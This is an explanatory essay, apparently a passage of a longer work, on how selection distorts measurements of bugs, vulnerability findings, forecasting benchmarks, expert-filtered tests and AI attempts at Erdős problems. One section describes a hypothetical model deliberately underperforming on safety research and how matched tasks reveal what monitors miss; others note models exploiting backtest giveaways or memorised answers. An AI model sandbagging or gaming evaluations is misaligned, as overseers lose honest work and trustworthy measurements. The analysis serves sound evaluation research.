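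A Good-Turing estimate is useful even if the fuzzer has found no errors. An input that exposed an error would then belong to a new species, so the chance of exposing an error can't exceed the chance of finding a new species. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helped certify medical devices. The certification scheme had no rule for how much fuzzing was enough, and the decision depended mostly on a researcher's experience. Such a scheme could at least set a threshold on the Good-Turing estimate.

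The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future inputs come from the same process as past ones. It doesn't assume that similar inputs behave alike, so it avoids the old objection that software is discontinuous and that behaviour on tested inputs is therefore no guide to behaviour on others. Many fuzzers violate the assumption about future inputs to some extent, because they choose new inputs according to how earlier ones did. Böhme ran one such fuzzer, AFL, on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias, which shrank as AFL generated more inputs.

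The guarantee still covers only inputs that the fuzzer could generate and errors that the accompanying checks could detect. Böhme notes that a check for memory errors may miss an input that gives its sender extra privileges. A small risk per input can also mean many errors when there are many inputs. In 2018, Google's fuzzing service ran about 10 trillion inputs a day on some 50 projects. At a risk of one in 100 million per input, that would mean about 2,000 error-exposing inputs per project every day.

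Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, consider human users instead of a fuzzer. If each observation is one user's encounter with a bug during beta testing, $f_1/n$ estimates the chance that the next user's encounter is with a bug that testing missed. They call it an upper bound because on average it is never too low. A bug that only one user met still counts towards the estimated risk from unknown bugs, even though it is now known.

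A developer has only one set of reports, though, and in a single set the estimate can easily be too low. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs:

| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true risk | Samples where the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

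With 25 encounters, the "bound" held in little more than half of the samples. It became dependable only when almost no bugs were left to find; at 100 encounters, about 89% of the samples already contained all 20 bugs. A developer who wants a bound that usually holds for a single sample has to add a margin for chance.

The data also have to record every encounter with a bug. A bug tracker that merges duplicate reports lists each bug once, so $f_1/n$ is 100% however thorough the testing was. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore ask for data such as crash reports that show how many users encountered each bug.

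They argue that the bound also covers bugs hidden behind other bugs, because only users who get past the first bug can reach the ones behind it. This is true of the build that people tested. But if half of all users couldn't sign in and the developer fixes that before release, those users will reach code they never ran during testing, and the old estimate doesn't cover the bugs they may find there.

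### When attackers search differently

The Good-Turing estimate applies only to the people or process that produced the observations. In the 200-bug program, 61 deep bugs were still unknown after 1,000 reports, and the users' next failure had a 3% chance of coming from one of them. Suppose an attacker searches where users rarely go, so that each deep bug accounts for 0.95% of the attacker's finds and each shallow one for 0.05%. The chance that the attacker's next find is a bug unknown to the developer is then 61 × 0.95%, or about 58%.

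More reports from users would lower both figures, but the attacker's would fall slowly. Any bugs that never occur in ordinary use add nothing to the estimate, however many reports arrive. The users' resolution probability for those bugs is zero, and no calculation based only on users' reports can correct for that.

In the browser Firefox, new searchers found security flaws that earlier ones had missed. Its code had been through decades of security review when Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, searched it for two weeks in early 2026. According to Aggarwal and Singh, the model produced 112 bug reports, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed 22 security flaws. Mozilla later tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 flaws in a single release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that this was more than ten times the number from an earlier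 release with Opus 4.6. The amount of searching may have differed, so the ratio doesn't measure the models' relative skill. But one searcher's low rate of new finds was poor evidence that few flaws remained for the next to find.

### Is there a total to estimate?

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that modern deployed software always contains more undiscovered vulnerabilities, so the number remaining is not a well-formed quantity. Part of the argument rests on Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, such as never leaking a password. Spring recommends putting money into fast patching and resilient systems instead of trying to find every flaw.

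Rice's theorem alone does not support so strong a conclusion, because it only rules out a procedure that works for all programs. Someone may still prove that one particular program is free of a particular kind of flaw. For example, a program that ignores its input and prints one word will never leak a password. And although there is no general way to certify that a list of flaws is complete, the list may still be finite.

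Vulnerabilities are also hard to count because of how they are defined. Spring explains that a vulnerability is something that allows a violation of a security policy, and policies differ between organisations and change over time. A server that answers queries from anybody on the internet may be working as intended at one company and be a security hole at another. The total number of vulnerabilities therefore has no definite value until somebody settles the policy.

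Different searchers sometimes find the same flaw, which would rarely happen if the supply of flaws were unlimited in practice. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger also has more than 1,600 entries marked as duplicates. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes these to other people finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so most of this overlap is between searches by similar models. The overlap is evidence that easily found flaws are limited in number, but there could still be a vast supply of flaws that are harder to find.

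Spring's objection thus has some force against capture-recapture, which needs a finite total number of bugs, but much less against the Good-Turing estimate, which measures the chance that the next failure comes from an unknown bug. That chance would be well defined even if the program had infinitely many bugs.

### What Project Glasswing's figures cover

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for finding security flaws. Anthropic also uses the model to scan open-source software, and by May it had covered more than 1,000 projects. The model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity.

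Anthropic applied the 62.4% confirmation rate to all 6,202 candidates and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That would be sound if the 1,752 assessed candidates were a random sample. Anthropic's account gives no sign that they were, and its later documents describe giving priority to the more severe findings. If reviewers started with the candidates that looked most convincing, the rest will be confirmed at a lower rate. If that rate were half as high for the remaining 4,450, the total would be about 2,500. If reviewers started with the most intricate candidates, the total could exceed 3,900. Without any assumption about the unassessed candidates, it could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

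Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human review as the bottleneck. A shortage of reviewers makes the order in which they review candidates important, but it need not cause bias, since they could still choose candidates at random.

By 2 November, the public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates of all severities. Security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that this rate is based on only about 17% of the candidates.

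The rate rose from 91.4% in late August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the August counts as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 valid. Between the two dates, the number reviewed grew by 1,368 and the number valid by 1,433. New reviews alone could have added at most 1,368 valid candidates, so Anthropic must have revised some earlier counts.

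"Valid" is also a weaker standard than it may seem. Anthropic includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers, the people who look after the software, don't intend to fix. Maintainers also take a milder view of severity. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. (Those findings are a selected group too, since maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory.)

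According to VulnCheck, curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's opt-in scanner, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The curl project rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine, so six of the 25 settled reports, or 24%, were vulnerabilities. This is a reason not to assume a 94% rate for unreviewed candidates, but 24% is not a fair estimate for all of them either, because curl is a single, unusually well-examined project and its rejections would include any real bugs that pose no security risk.

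VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, calls the overall results underwhelming because the ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629. Cornelißen explains that the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed". The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same two months. The 629 fixes cover only 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, but many of those reports were recent, and a report without a fix may still describe a real flaw.

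VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of security flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. The low count is weak evidence that the rest were harmless. Anthropic normally tells maintainers about a flaw before publishing it, which gives them time to release a patch before attackers learn of it. An attack is also counted only if somebody notices it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds too much for outsiders to judge the data. Some secrecy is hard to avoid while flaws remain unpatched, but Anthropic could publish how it chooses candidates for review without exposing anybody to attack.

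Even a perfect review of all 37,966 candidates would show what share of them are real, but not how many flaws the model missed. Measuring the model's *catch rate*, the share of real flaws it finds, requires knowing about some flaws independently of the search. One way is to plant them. At a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, AI systems found 37% of the planted flaws in 2024 and 86% a year later, according to Aggarwal and Singh. They also found 18 real flaws in the final, but nobody knows how many there were. The 86% applies to real flaws only if they are about as easy to find as planted ones.

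### Misbehaviour that monitors miss

Developers who look for harmful behaviour in AI models face the same difficulty, because a monitor's log contains only the cases it caught. Developers can use matched tasks to measure some kinds of misbehaviour without catching each instance. Suppose a developer suspects that a model deliberately does worse work on safety research. The developer prepares 2,000 similar coding tasks and presents a random half as safety research and the rest as ordinary product work. The model completes 100 of the 1,000 tasks presented as safety research and 160 of the 1,000 presented as product work.

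A single failed item reveals little, since the model failed most items under both framings. But comparing the averages exposes a shortfall of about 60 items, however many cases the developer's monitors flagged. If the monitors had correctly flagged six of those 60, their catch rate would be 10%, but somebody who saw only the six flags couldn't tell whether they had caught six cases out of 60 or six out of seven.

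The 60 is a net figure, so more items could be affected if the safety framing helped on some others. It also applies only to tasks like those in the comparison. A developer has to suspect a behaviour before designing matched tasks to measure it.

The same uncertainty affects trends. If a monitor flags half as many cases after a new round of training, the model may be behaving better or the monitor may be missing more. To find out which, a developer needs to estimate the catch rate, using matched tasks, planted cases or a random audit of work the monitor didn't flag.

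## What happens to a test built from settled questions?

A test needs an answer key, so people who build tests tend to keep only questions with settled answers. For example, this can distort scores on forecasting questions, because many of them can settle early in only one direction.

Suppose 1,000 questions each ask whether some event will happen within five years, and 300 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the period. After one year, 60 events have happened, so 60 questions have resolved, all to yes. The other 940 are still open, because a question can resolve to no only at the deadline.

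The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared error of the probability, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. One forecaster here answers 99% to everything, and another always answers 30%, the true rate:

| Questions counted | Always 99% | Always 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 resolved after one year | 0.0001 | 0.49 |
| All 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The 99% forecaster looks almost perfect after one year but is much worse than a coin toss on the full set. Waiting doesn't help until the very end, because even after four years, all 240 resolved questions have resolved to yes.

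The covariance identity applies here too, with the event happening in place of an answer being correct. The covariance between happening and being resolved is 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.042. Dividing this by the resolved share of 0.06 gives 0.70, the gap between the recorded yes rate of 100% and the true rate of 30%.

The direction of the bias depends on how the questions are worded. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so before then the question could only resolve to no. A forecaster who always answers 1% would score well on a set of early-resolved questions like that one.

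### Backtests that give away the answer

To avoid waiting years for a score, researchers often run a *backtest*, which tests a forecaster on past questions while restricting it to information from before some earlier date. Paleka and colleagues compare this to answering questions from a time traveller. Suppose a visitor from 2035 asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040, and can already grade the answer. The answer has to be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040.

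They found such giveaways in published datasets. Danny Halawi and colleagues had collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, but hadn't removed those with much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions could be answered without forecasting because they had resolved early. In a dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%.

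Even 3.8% of questions can be enough to change a ranking. A forecaster who spots the trick and answers 99% on those questions instead of 30% lowers its average Brier score by 0.038 × 0.49, or about 0.019. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested agents built on eight recent models, and the best five scored within about 0.01 of one another.

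A model can use the trick deliberately only if it detects that it is in a backtest, but a model that overestimates the chance of every event will also do well on questions that could only resolve to yes. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that flaws of this kind inflated anyone's published results, and the ranking of models would stay the same if they all exploited the flaws equally.

Their remedy is to keep a question only if, whatever its answer, the evaluator could have confirmed it by now. In practice this usually means keeping questions whose deadline has passed and dropping the rest, even those that have already resolved. Whether a question enters the test then depends on its recorded deadline rather than its outcome.

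In the example, the rule removes all 1,000 questions until the fifth year. An evaluator could instead ask whether each event will happen within one year. After a year, that gives 60 yeses and 940 noes, and a calibrated forecaster who answers 6% scores 0.056, while the 99% forecaster scores 0.92. But this tests one-year forecasting, and skill at that range may not carry over to five years.

For AI models the usable period is also short, because the questions have to resolve after the model's training data end. Paleka and colleagues observe that the gap between this cutoff and a model's release has been shrinking. Researchers often filter for quality by requiring a minimum number of human forecasters per question, which worsens the shortage of questions because it tends to remove those that resolve quickly.

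### Questions written from the news

Some researchers avoid the shortage by having a language model read news articles and write questions that somebody could have asked before the events. The resulting set is skewed toward things that happened, because journalists mostly cover those and seldom report, for example, that schools in Washington stayed open this week.

One question in a dataset by Hui Dai and colleagues was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of the dataset's questions are overly specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective.

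They checked for shortcuts by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on some of the questions and testing it on later ones, without access to news or search. Its accuracy exceeded 80% on yes-or-no questions from the dataset, balanced so that a constant answer would get 50%, and reached up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%. Its accuracy was only 55% on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, another forecasting platform. A model that old can hardly have been predicting the events of 2024, so it must have used patterns in how the dataset's questions were written.

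Editing the wording solves part of this, but it doesn't change which events the questions are about. The pipeline in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) has a language model look for the answer in a question's background and resolution criteria and replace it with something generic. According to Wang and colleagues, over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before editing.

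Missing topics are harder to notice. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so nobody generates a question about its autumn revenue. Someone could reasonably have asked a forecaster that question in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero.

### Do the benchmarks of 2026 follow the rule?

Some tests follow this rule for part of their questions. ForecastBench, which publishes new questions about future events, takes some from prediction markets and builds others from data series, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date than it is now. Questions of the second kind resolve on their set date whether the answer is yes or no. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used 200 of these, each with several dates, and got 591 outcomes from the dates that had already passed. Questions with later dates drop out regardless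 of their answers, as the rule requires.

Market questions are a bigger problem. FABench, Wang and colleagues' benchmark, has 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. All had settled by 17 September, 78 days later, although some deadlines were as far off as 184 days. Early settlement is often harmless, since a company that publishes its earnings before the last permitted date could have reported good or bad ones. But one of the paper's example market questions asks whether GPT-6 will come out by 30 September 2026, and markets qualified only if they had resolved by 16 September. This question could not have resolved to no by then, so it could have entered the set only if its answer was yes.

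Wang and colleagues carefully screened web pages to stop agents from reading about the outcomes, withholding 16% of the roughly 300,000 pages reviewed in one setting. But screening pages can't remove a clue that comes from the choice of questions. This problem probably affects a minority of the set, because only 111 questions ask whether an event will happen by a deadline, and the median deadline across all questions was 62 days away, well inside the window. Yes is the answer to 62% of the questions, but a forecaster who always said 62% would get a Brier score of 0.236, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

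An earlier FABench set of 300 market questions from March 2026 has deadlines up to 671 days away, so some of those questions must also have settled before their deadlines. Of the 300, 22% resolved to yes. The reported scores imply a yes rate of about 25% among the 110 that had resolved by the end of April, so the earliest questions to resolve were only slightly more likely to resolve to yes. The tilt toward yes can therefore be much milder in real data than in the five-year example, because many markets have short deadlines.

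However, a low yes rate is weak reassurance. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) used ForecastBench market questions that had a final resolution, and 15% of its answers are yes. The rate for all questions, including those still open, could be even lower.

The Hindcast benchmark selects on the outcome more directly. According to Wang and colleagues, it keeps only markets where Reddit posts before the close strongly supported the side that later won. This removes the questions on which public opinion was wrong. Some of the failures that models shared in FABench came from such questions, including one about a film whose opening earned less than every box-office forecast the models found.

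A live benchmark collects forecasts before anyone knows the answers, so its questions can't reveal them. Its early scores can still be biased, because the market questions that resolve first may mostly have the answer yes. For questions that are still open, ForecastBench has used the human crowd's forecast in place of an outcome. If a crowd in the five-year example correctly put each of the 940 open questions at 26% after a year, the 30% forecaster would score about 0.03 and the 99% forecaster about 0.51, which restores the correct ranking. But a forecaster who knew better than the crowd would be penalized for disagreeing with it, and a model could score well by copying the crowd's forecast.

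### Dropping the questions that experts dispute

Some questions never get an answer because their wording doesn't settle what would count as one, and forecasting platforms annul them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates that 3.9% of its machine-written questions would be annulled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Leaving out shares that small can't move an accuracy figure by more than a few points.

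Test builders in other fields sometimes discard far more. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and its best-known part, Diamond, contains 198 of them. According to *GPQA Diamond* (2026), both expert annotators answered these questions correctly, and most non-experts got them wrong.

The two conditions push a model's score in opposite directions. Of the 1,000 tasks, 300 are hard, and the model gets half of those right. Suppose 150 of the hard tasks are clearly worded and 150 are murky, and the model gets 70% of the clear ones and 30% of the murky ones right, while a typical expert gets 80% and 40%. A test builder drops all 700 easy tasks because non-experts can do them, then keeps a hard task only if two experts independently get it right. That leaves 150 × 0.8² = 96 clear tasks and 150 × 0.4² = 24 murky ones.

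| Who answers | All 300 hard tasks | The 120 kept |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 50% | 62% |
| A rival model (60% of clear tasks, 44% of murky ones) | 52% | 57% |
| The two experts who did the selecting | 60% | 100% |
| A new expert | 60% | 72% |

The model's 62% understates its accuracy on all tasks, which is 78%, and overstates its accuracy on hard ones. The rival is slightly better on hard tasks but scores five points lower, because the builder discarded most of the murky tasks on which the rival was ahead.

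The experts' scores on the kept tasks are also misleading. *GPQA Diamond* reports that PhD-level experts answered 69.7% of the 198 questions correctly. If a question qualified only when both annotators got it right, those annotators would score 100%, so either the 69.7% comes from other people or the rule was looser than that. One would expect new experts to score lower, since some of the original correct answers were lucky.

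It is still fine to drop a question that has no correct answer. But the resulting score covers only questions on which experts agree, and people also use AI models for questions on which experts disagree.

Disputed items can make up much of the material when people rate things like toxicity or helpfulness. Many developers now use a language model to judge other models' answers, and they choose the judge by how often it agrees with human raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a rater could reasonably give more than one rating but has to choose one. The paper doesn't study dropping such items, but dropping them discards the same information as forcing a choice.

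Suppose that 70 of 100 comments are clear, and the other 30 are toxic on one reading of the instructions and acceptable on another. Human raters who must choose call all 30 acceptable. Judge A also sees both readings, but calls the 30 toxic when it has to choose. Judge B sees only the reading that makes them acceptable. Both judges are right about the 70 clear comments.

| How the judges are compared | Judge A | Judge B |
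|---|---|---|
| Agreement with humans, one rating each | 70% | 100% |
| Agreement after dropping the 30 disputed comments | 100% | 100% |
| Same decisions as humans on removing anything arguably toxic, when each may give several ratings | 100% | 70% |

A moderator who wants to remove anything arguably toxic needs judge A. But judge B scores better on forced ratings, and dropping the disputed comments makes the two look equal.

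Guerdan and colleagues found reversals like this across 11 rating tasks. The usual method chose judges that performed up to about 30% worse than the ones chosen by their own method. In one comparison on toxicity, the best of eight judges ranked seventh under forced ratings. They also proved that forced ratings can't show which ratings people would have accepted unless the instructions specify what to do when several are reasonable.

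The human ratings behind these rankings are partly assumed. The existing datasets contained only forced ratings, so the researchers had to vary how often a person who chose one rating would also have accepted the other. When that was rare, the best conventional measure did nearly as well as theirs, but a gap appeared at around 20% to 30%. A developer can estimate this rate for a task by collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample. In their experiments, 100 such items were enough to recover most of the benefit. Adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions is even simpler.

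### Broken items among the remaining failures

As models improve, they get fewer and fewer ordinary questions wrong. In May, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA clearly saturated and suggested harder kinds of test, including unsolved mathematics. By September, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed the top model at 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions, and the next at 95.20%, half a question behind. When models miss so few questions, a handful of errors in the answer key could decide their ranking.

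Broken items accumulate among the failures because better models stop failing the sound ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tasks, spread evenly over easy and hard, have faulty tests that reject every answer. A model with true accuracy $a$ then passes $900a$ tasks and fails the rest:

| True accuracy | Recorded accuracy | Failures | Share of failures that are broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 70.2% | 298 | 34% |
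| 90% | 81.0% | 190 | 53% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 145 | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 109 | 92% |

Going from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the model's real errors, but its recorded failures fall by only a quarter.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of such leftovers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and a model's fix counts as right if it passes software tests. Three experts had already screened each problem in 2024. For the audit, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one.

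They found serious flaws in 82 problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for extra features that the description hadn't asked for, and the remaining seven had other faults.

The 59.4% rate covers only problems that o3 struggled with, so it does not apply to all 500. If the other 362 are sound, 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures. If it failed all 82 flawed problems, they would make up 86% of its failures.

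However, models did pass some of them, which is also a bad sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from a later version of the software. Once a model has solved most of the sound problems, it can gain further points if its training data included the answers.

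OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must also have passed some broken ones, making up at least about a tenth of the benchmark.

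Some of those passes may be undeserved. The second audit also found tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes through. Engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark in this category, and a review by AI agents, with a human making the final decision, put 4.1% there. An audit that starts from failures, like the first one, is likely to miss such tests because they pass fixes that should fail.

Repairing a benchmark by checking only the failed tasks can therefore replace one bias with another. If a further 50 of the 1,000 tasks accept any answer, the model with a true accuracy of 78% passes those 50 and 663 of the 850 sound tasks, so its recorded accuracy is 71.3%. Removing the 100 tasks that reject every answer raises this to 713/900, or 79.2%, which is higher than the true 78%.

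## What do success counts on open problems leave out?

When an AI system is reported to have solved an open mathematical problem, readers usually don't learn how many other problems it tried. A benchmark, by contrast, has a fixed list of tasks, so even if its tests are faulty, anyone can see how many the model failed.

The Erdős problems are the best-known example. Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician, posed problems all his life. Some became famous, while others attracted almost no attention. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started collecting them on a website. By August 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Hobbyists, academics and AI companies had run models on the problems, and solving one had become an informal test of a model's mathematical ability.

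Each case here is an attempt, and its outcome is whether it produced a correct solution. Someone whose attempt makes no progress usually knows it, but the public finds out only if that person reports it.

### Easy problems that few people had tried

The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports a warning from Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, that nobody seriously tried many of the easier open problems, so one that has been open for 50 years may not have resisted 50 years of effort. An AI system can work through hundreds of obscure problems with little effort, so the ones it solves without human help tend to be neglected problems with short solutions.

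Some problems counted as open had already been solved. On Christmas Day 2025, a student posted what looked like the first solution of an Erdős problem by AI alone, but another user soon found an answer in a paper Erdős had published in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that another "open" problem turned out to be a question from the 2012 contest to select China's Olympiad team.

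In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems marked as open. The model produced new solutions to four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. The success rate is 0.6% counting only the new solutions and 1.9% counting all 13.

But AI has also solved well-studied Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, single out numbers 90, 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and had been studied in many papers. A problem's reputation for difficulty isn't fully reliable either. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* raises the possibility that this reputation can be self-fulfilling, and that more supposedly hard problems will turn out to have easy solutions.

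Solving the easy problems first also makes the remaining list harder. Suppose the model in the running example has a 90% chance on every easy task and a 50% chance on every hard one, independently each time it tries. It attempts all 1,000 tasks and then retries only the ones it failed:

| Round | Tasks attempted | Solved | Success rate | Solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 780 | 78% | 78% |
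| 2 | 220 | 138 | 63% | 92% |
| 3 | 82 | 44 | 53% | 96% |

Even if a model never changes, its success rate falls as more of the remaining tasks are hard, and its total solved rises as it gets more tries. Both happen with a public list of open problems, so a success rate of 2% in January and 3% in September could hide a large improvement.

### Failed attempts that nobody reports

In a post on 17 January 2026, Tao (2026) described a strong bias against disclosing negative results. People who make no progress on an open problem have little reason to report it, and if they do, the report is less likely to spread. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, also says that "successes are announced and failures are not," and that the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help often remain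 undisclosed.

The error can be very large when successes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the public hears about all 20 successes but only 20 of the 980 failures. The recorded success rate is then 50%, although the true rate is 2%. As with selective verification of medical tests, the recorded odds of success equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two reporting rates, here 1/49 × 49 = 1. If nobody reports a failure, the recorded rate is 100% whatever the true rate is.

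On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten advances by an internal version of its model Astra, including solutions to problems 146 and 183, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. If OpenAI tried 20 problems at $2,000 each, its success rate was 50% and it spent $4,000 per solution, but the announcement is also compatible with 500 attempts, which would mean a 2% success rate and $100,000 per solution.

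Even published costs often cover only the successes, so a comparison of costs can omit a system's worst results. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, follows a convention from Google DeepMind and gives costs conditional on success. All 16 of its system's attempts at Erdős problem 125 ended in software errors, so the paper gives no cost for that problem, though it does count those errors as failures in its success rates.

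### Which answers a computer can check

Benchmark designers can avoid unreported failures by choosing the problems in advance and publishing every result. They then need a way to grade answers to problems that nobody has solved yet.

Two earlier benchmarks, HorizonMath and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, include only problems whose solution is an object that a program can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that this restriction leaves out most research mathematics, because most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement.

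Some of the problems may also have no solution. A program can confirm that a proposed graph has the required property, but if no such graph exists, no submission can pass. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable for this reason, so even a perfect mathematician would score only 60–90%. A model that solved ten of its 50 problems would have solved 20% of the total, but 22–33% of the solvable ones.

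FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, requires a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The model may prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a task can still be solved if its conjecture is false.

Problem 74, for example, concerns how many colours a graph needs if no two connected points may share one. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it would need only two after very few connections were deleted. They thought this would hold however slowly the permitted number of deletions grew with the size of the part. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model, proved that three colours always suffice if that number grows slowly enough. A benchmark that accepted only an example of such a graph could not have given credit for this proof.

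Requiring Lean also has drawbacks. Researchers must be able to state the problem using definitions in Lean's library, or short additions to it, and the model must prove any background result the library lacks. An OpenAI model's solution to problem 90 took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because of one missing result. A model that finds a correct argument but runs out of money while formalising it gets the same score as one that finds nothing. FrontierMath Erdős counts unverified attempts as failures, much as cardiac-arrest researchers count patients whose treatment ended early, so its scores probably understate mathematical ability.

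The format also doesn't count a proof that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, though mathematicians might accept that as a final result. A conjecture that nobody can prove or disprove from Lean's axioms is unsolvable in this format. And Lean checks that a proof matches the formal statement, but not that the statement captures what Erdős meant. Problem 741 asks about the "density" of certain sets of numbers. DeepMind's system disproved it under one definition of density and proved part of it under another, while a third version remains open.

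### Results with a known number of attempts

In a January post, Tao praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for starting a public record of attempts on Erdős problems that included the failures. He put the success rate at about one or two percent, with the successes overwhelmingly among the easier problems. With more than 600 problems open, even that rate would yield roughly six to twelve solutions, enough for a steady supply of news.

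In May, a Google DeepMind team reported running its system on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers and researchers had then formalised in an open-source collection. The system solved nine, or 2.5%. But one problem could contribute several statements, including parts and weaker variants. Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine statements to seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously solved four.

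For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures, about a tenth of those still open, based on their apparent difficulty and interest. A solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models got one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none, as did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

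| Who attempted what | Attempted | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, problems marked open (January) | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| DeepMind's later system, formalised statements (May) | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős (September) | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| Each of four other models, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 0 | 0% |

The 2.5% and 2.9% look alike, but Astra's result is much more impressive because Bloom had left out the easy problems.

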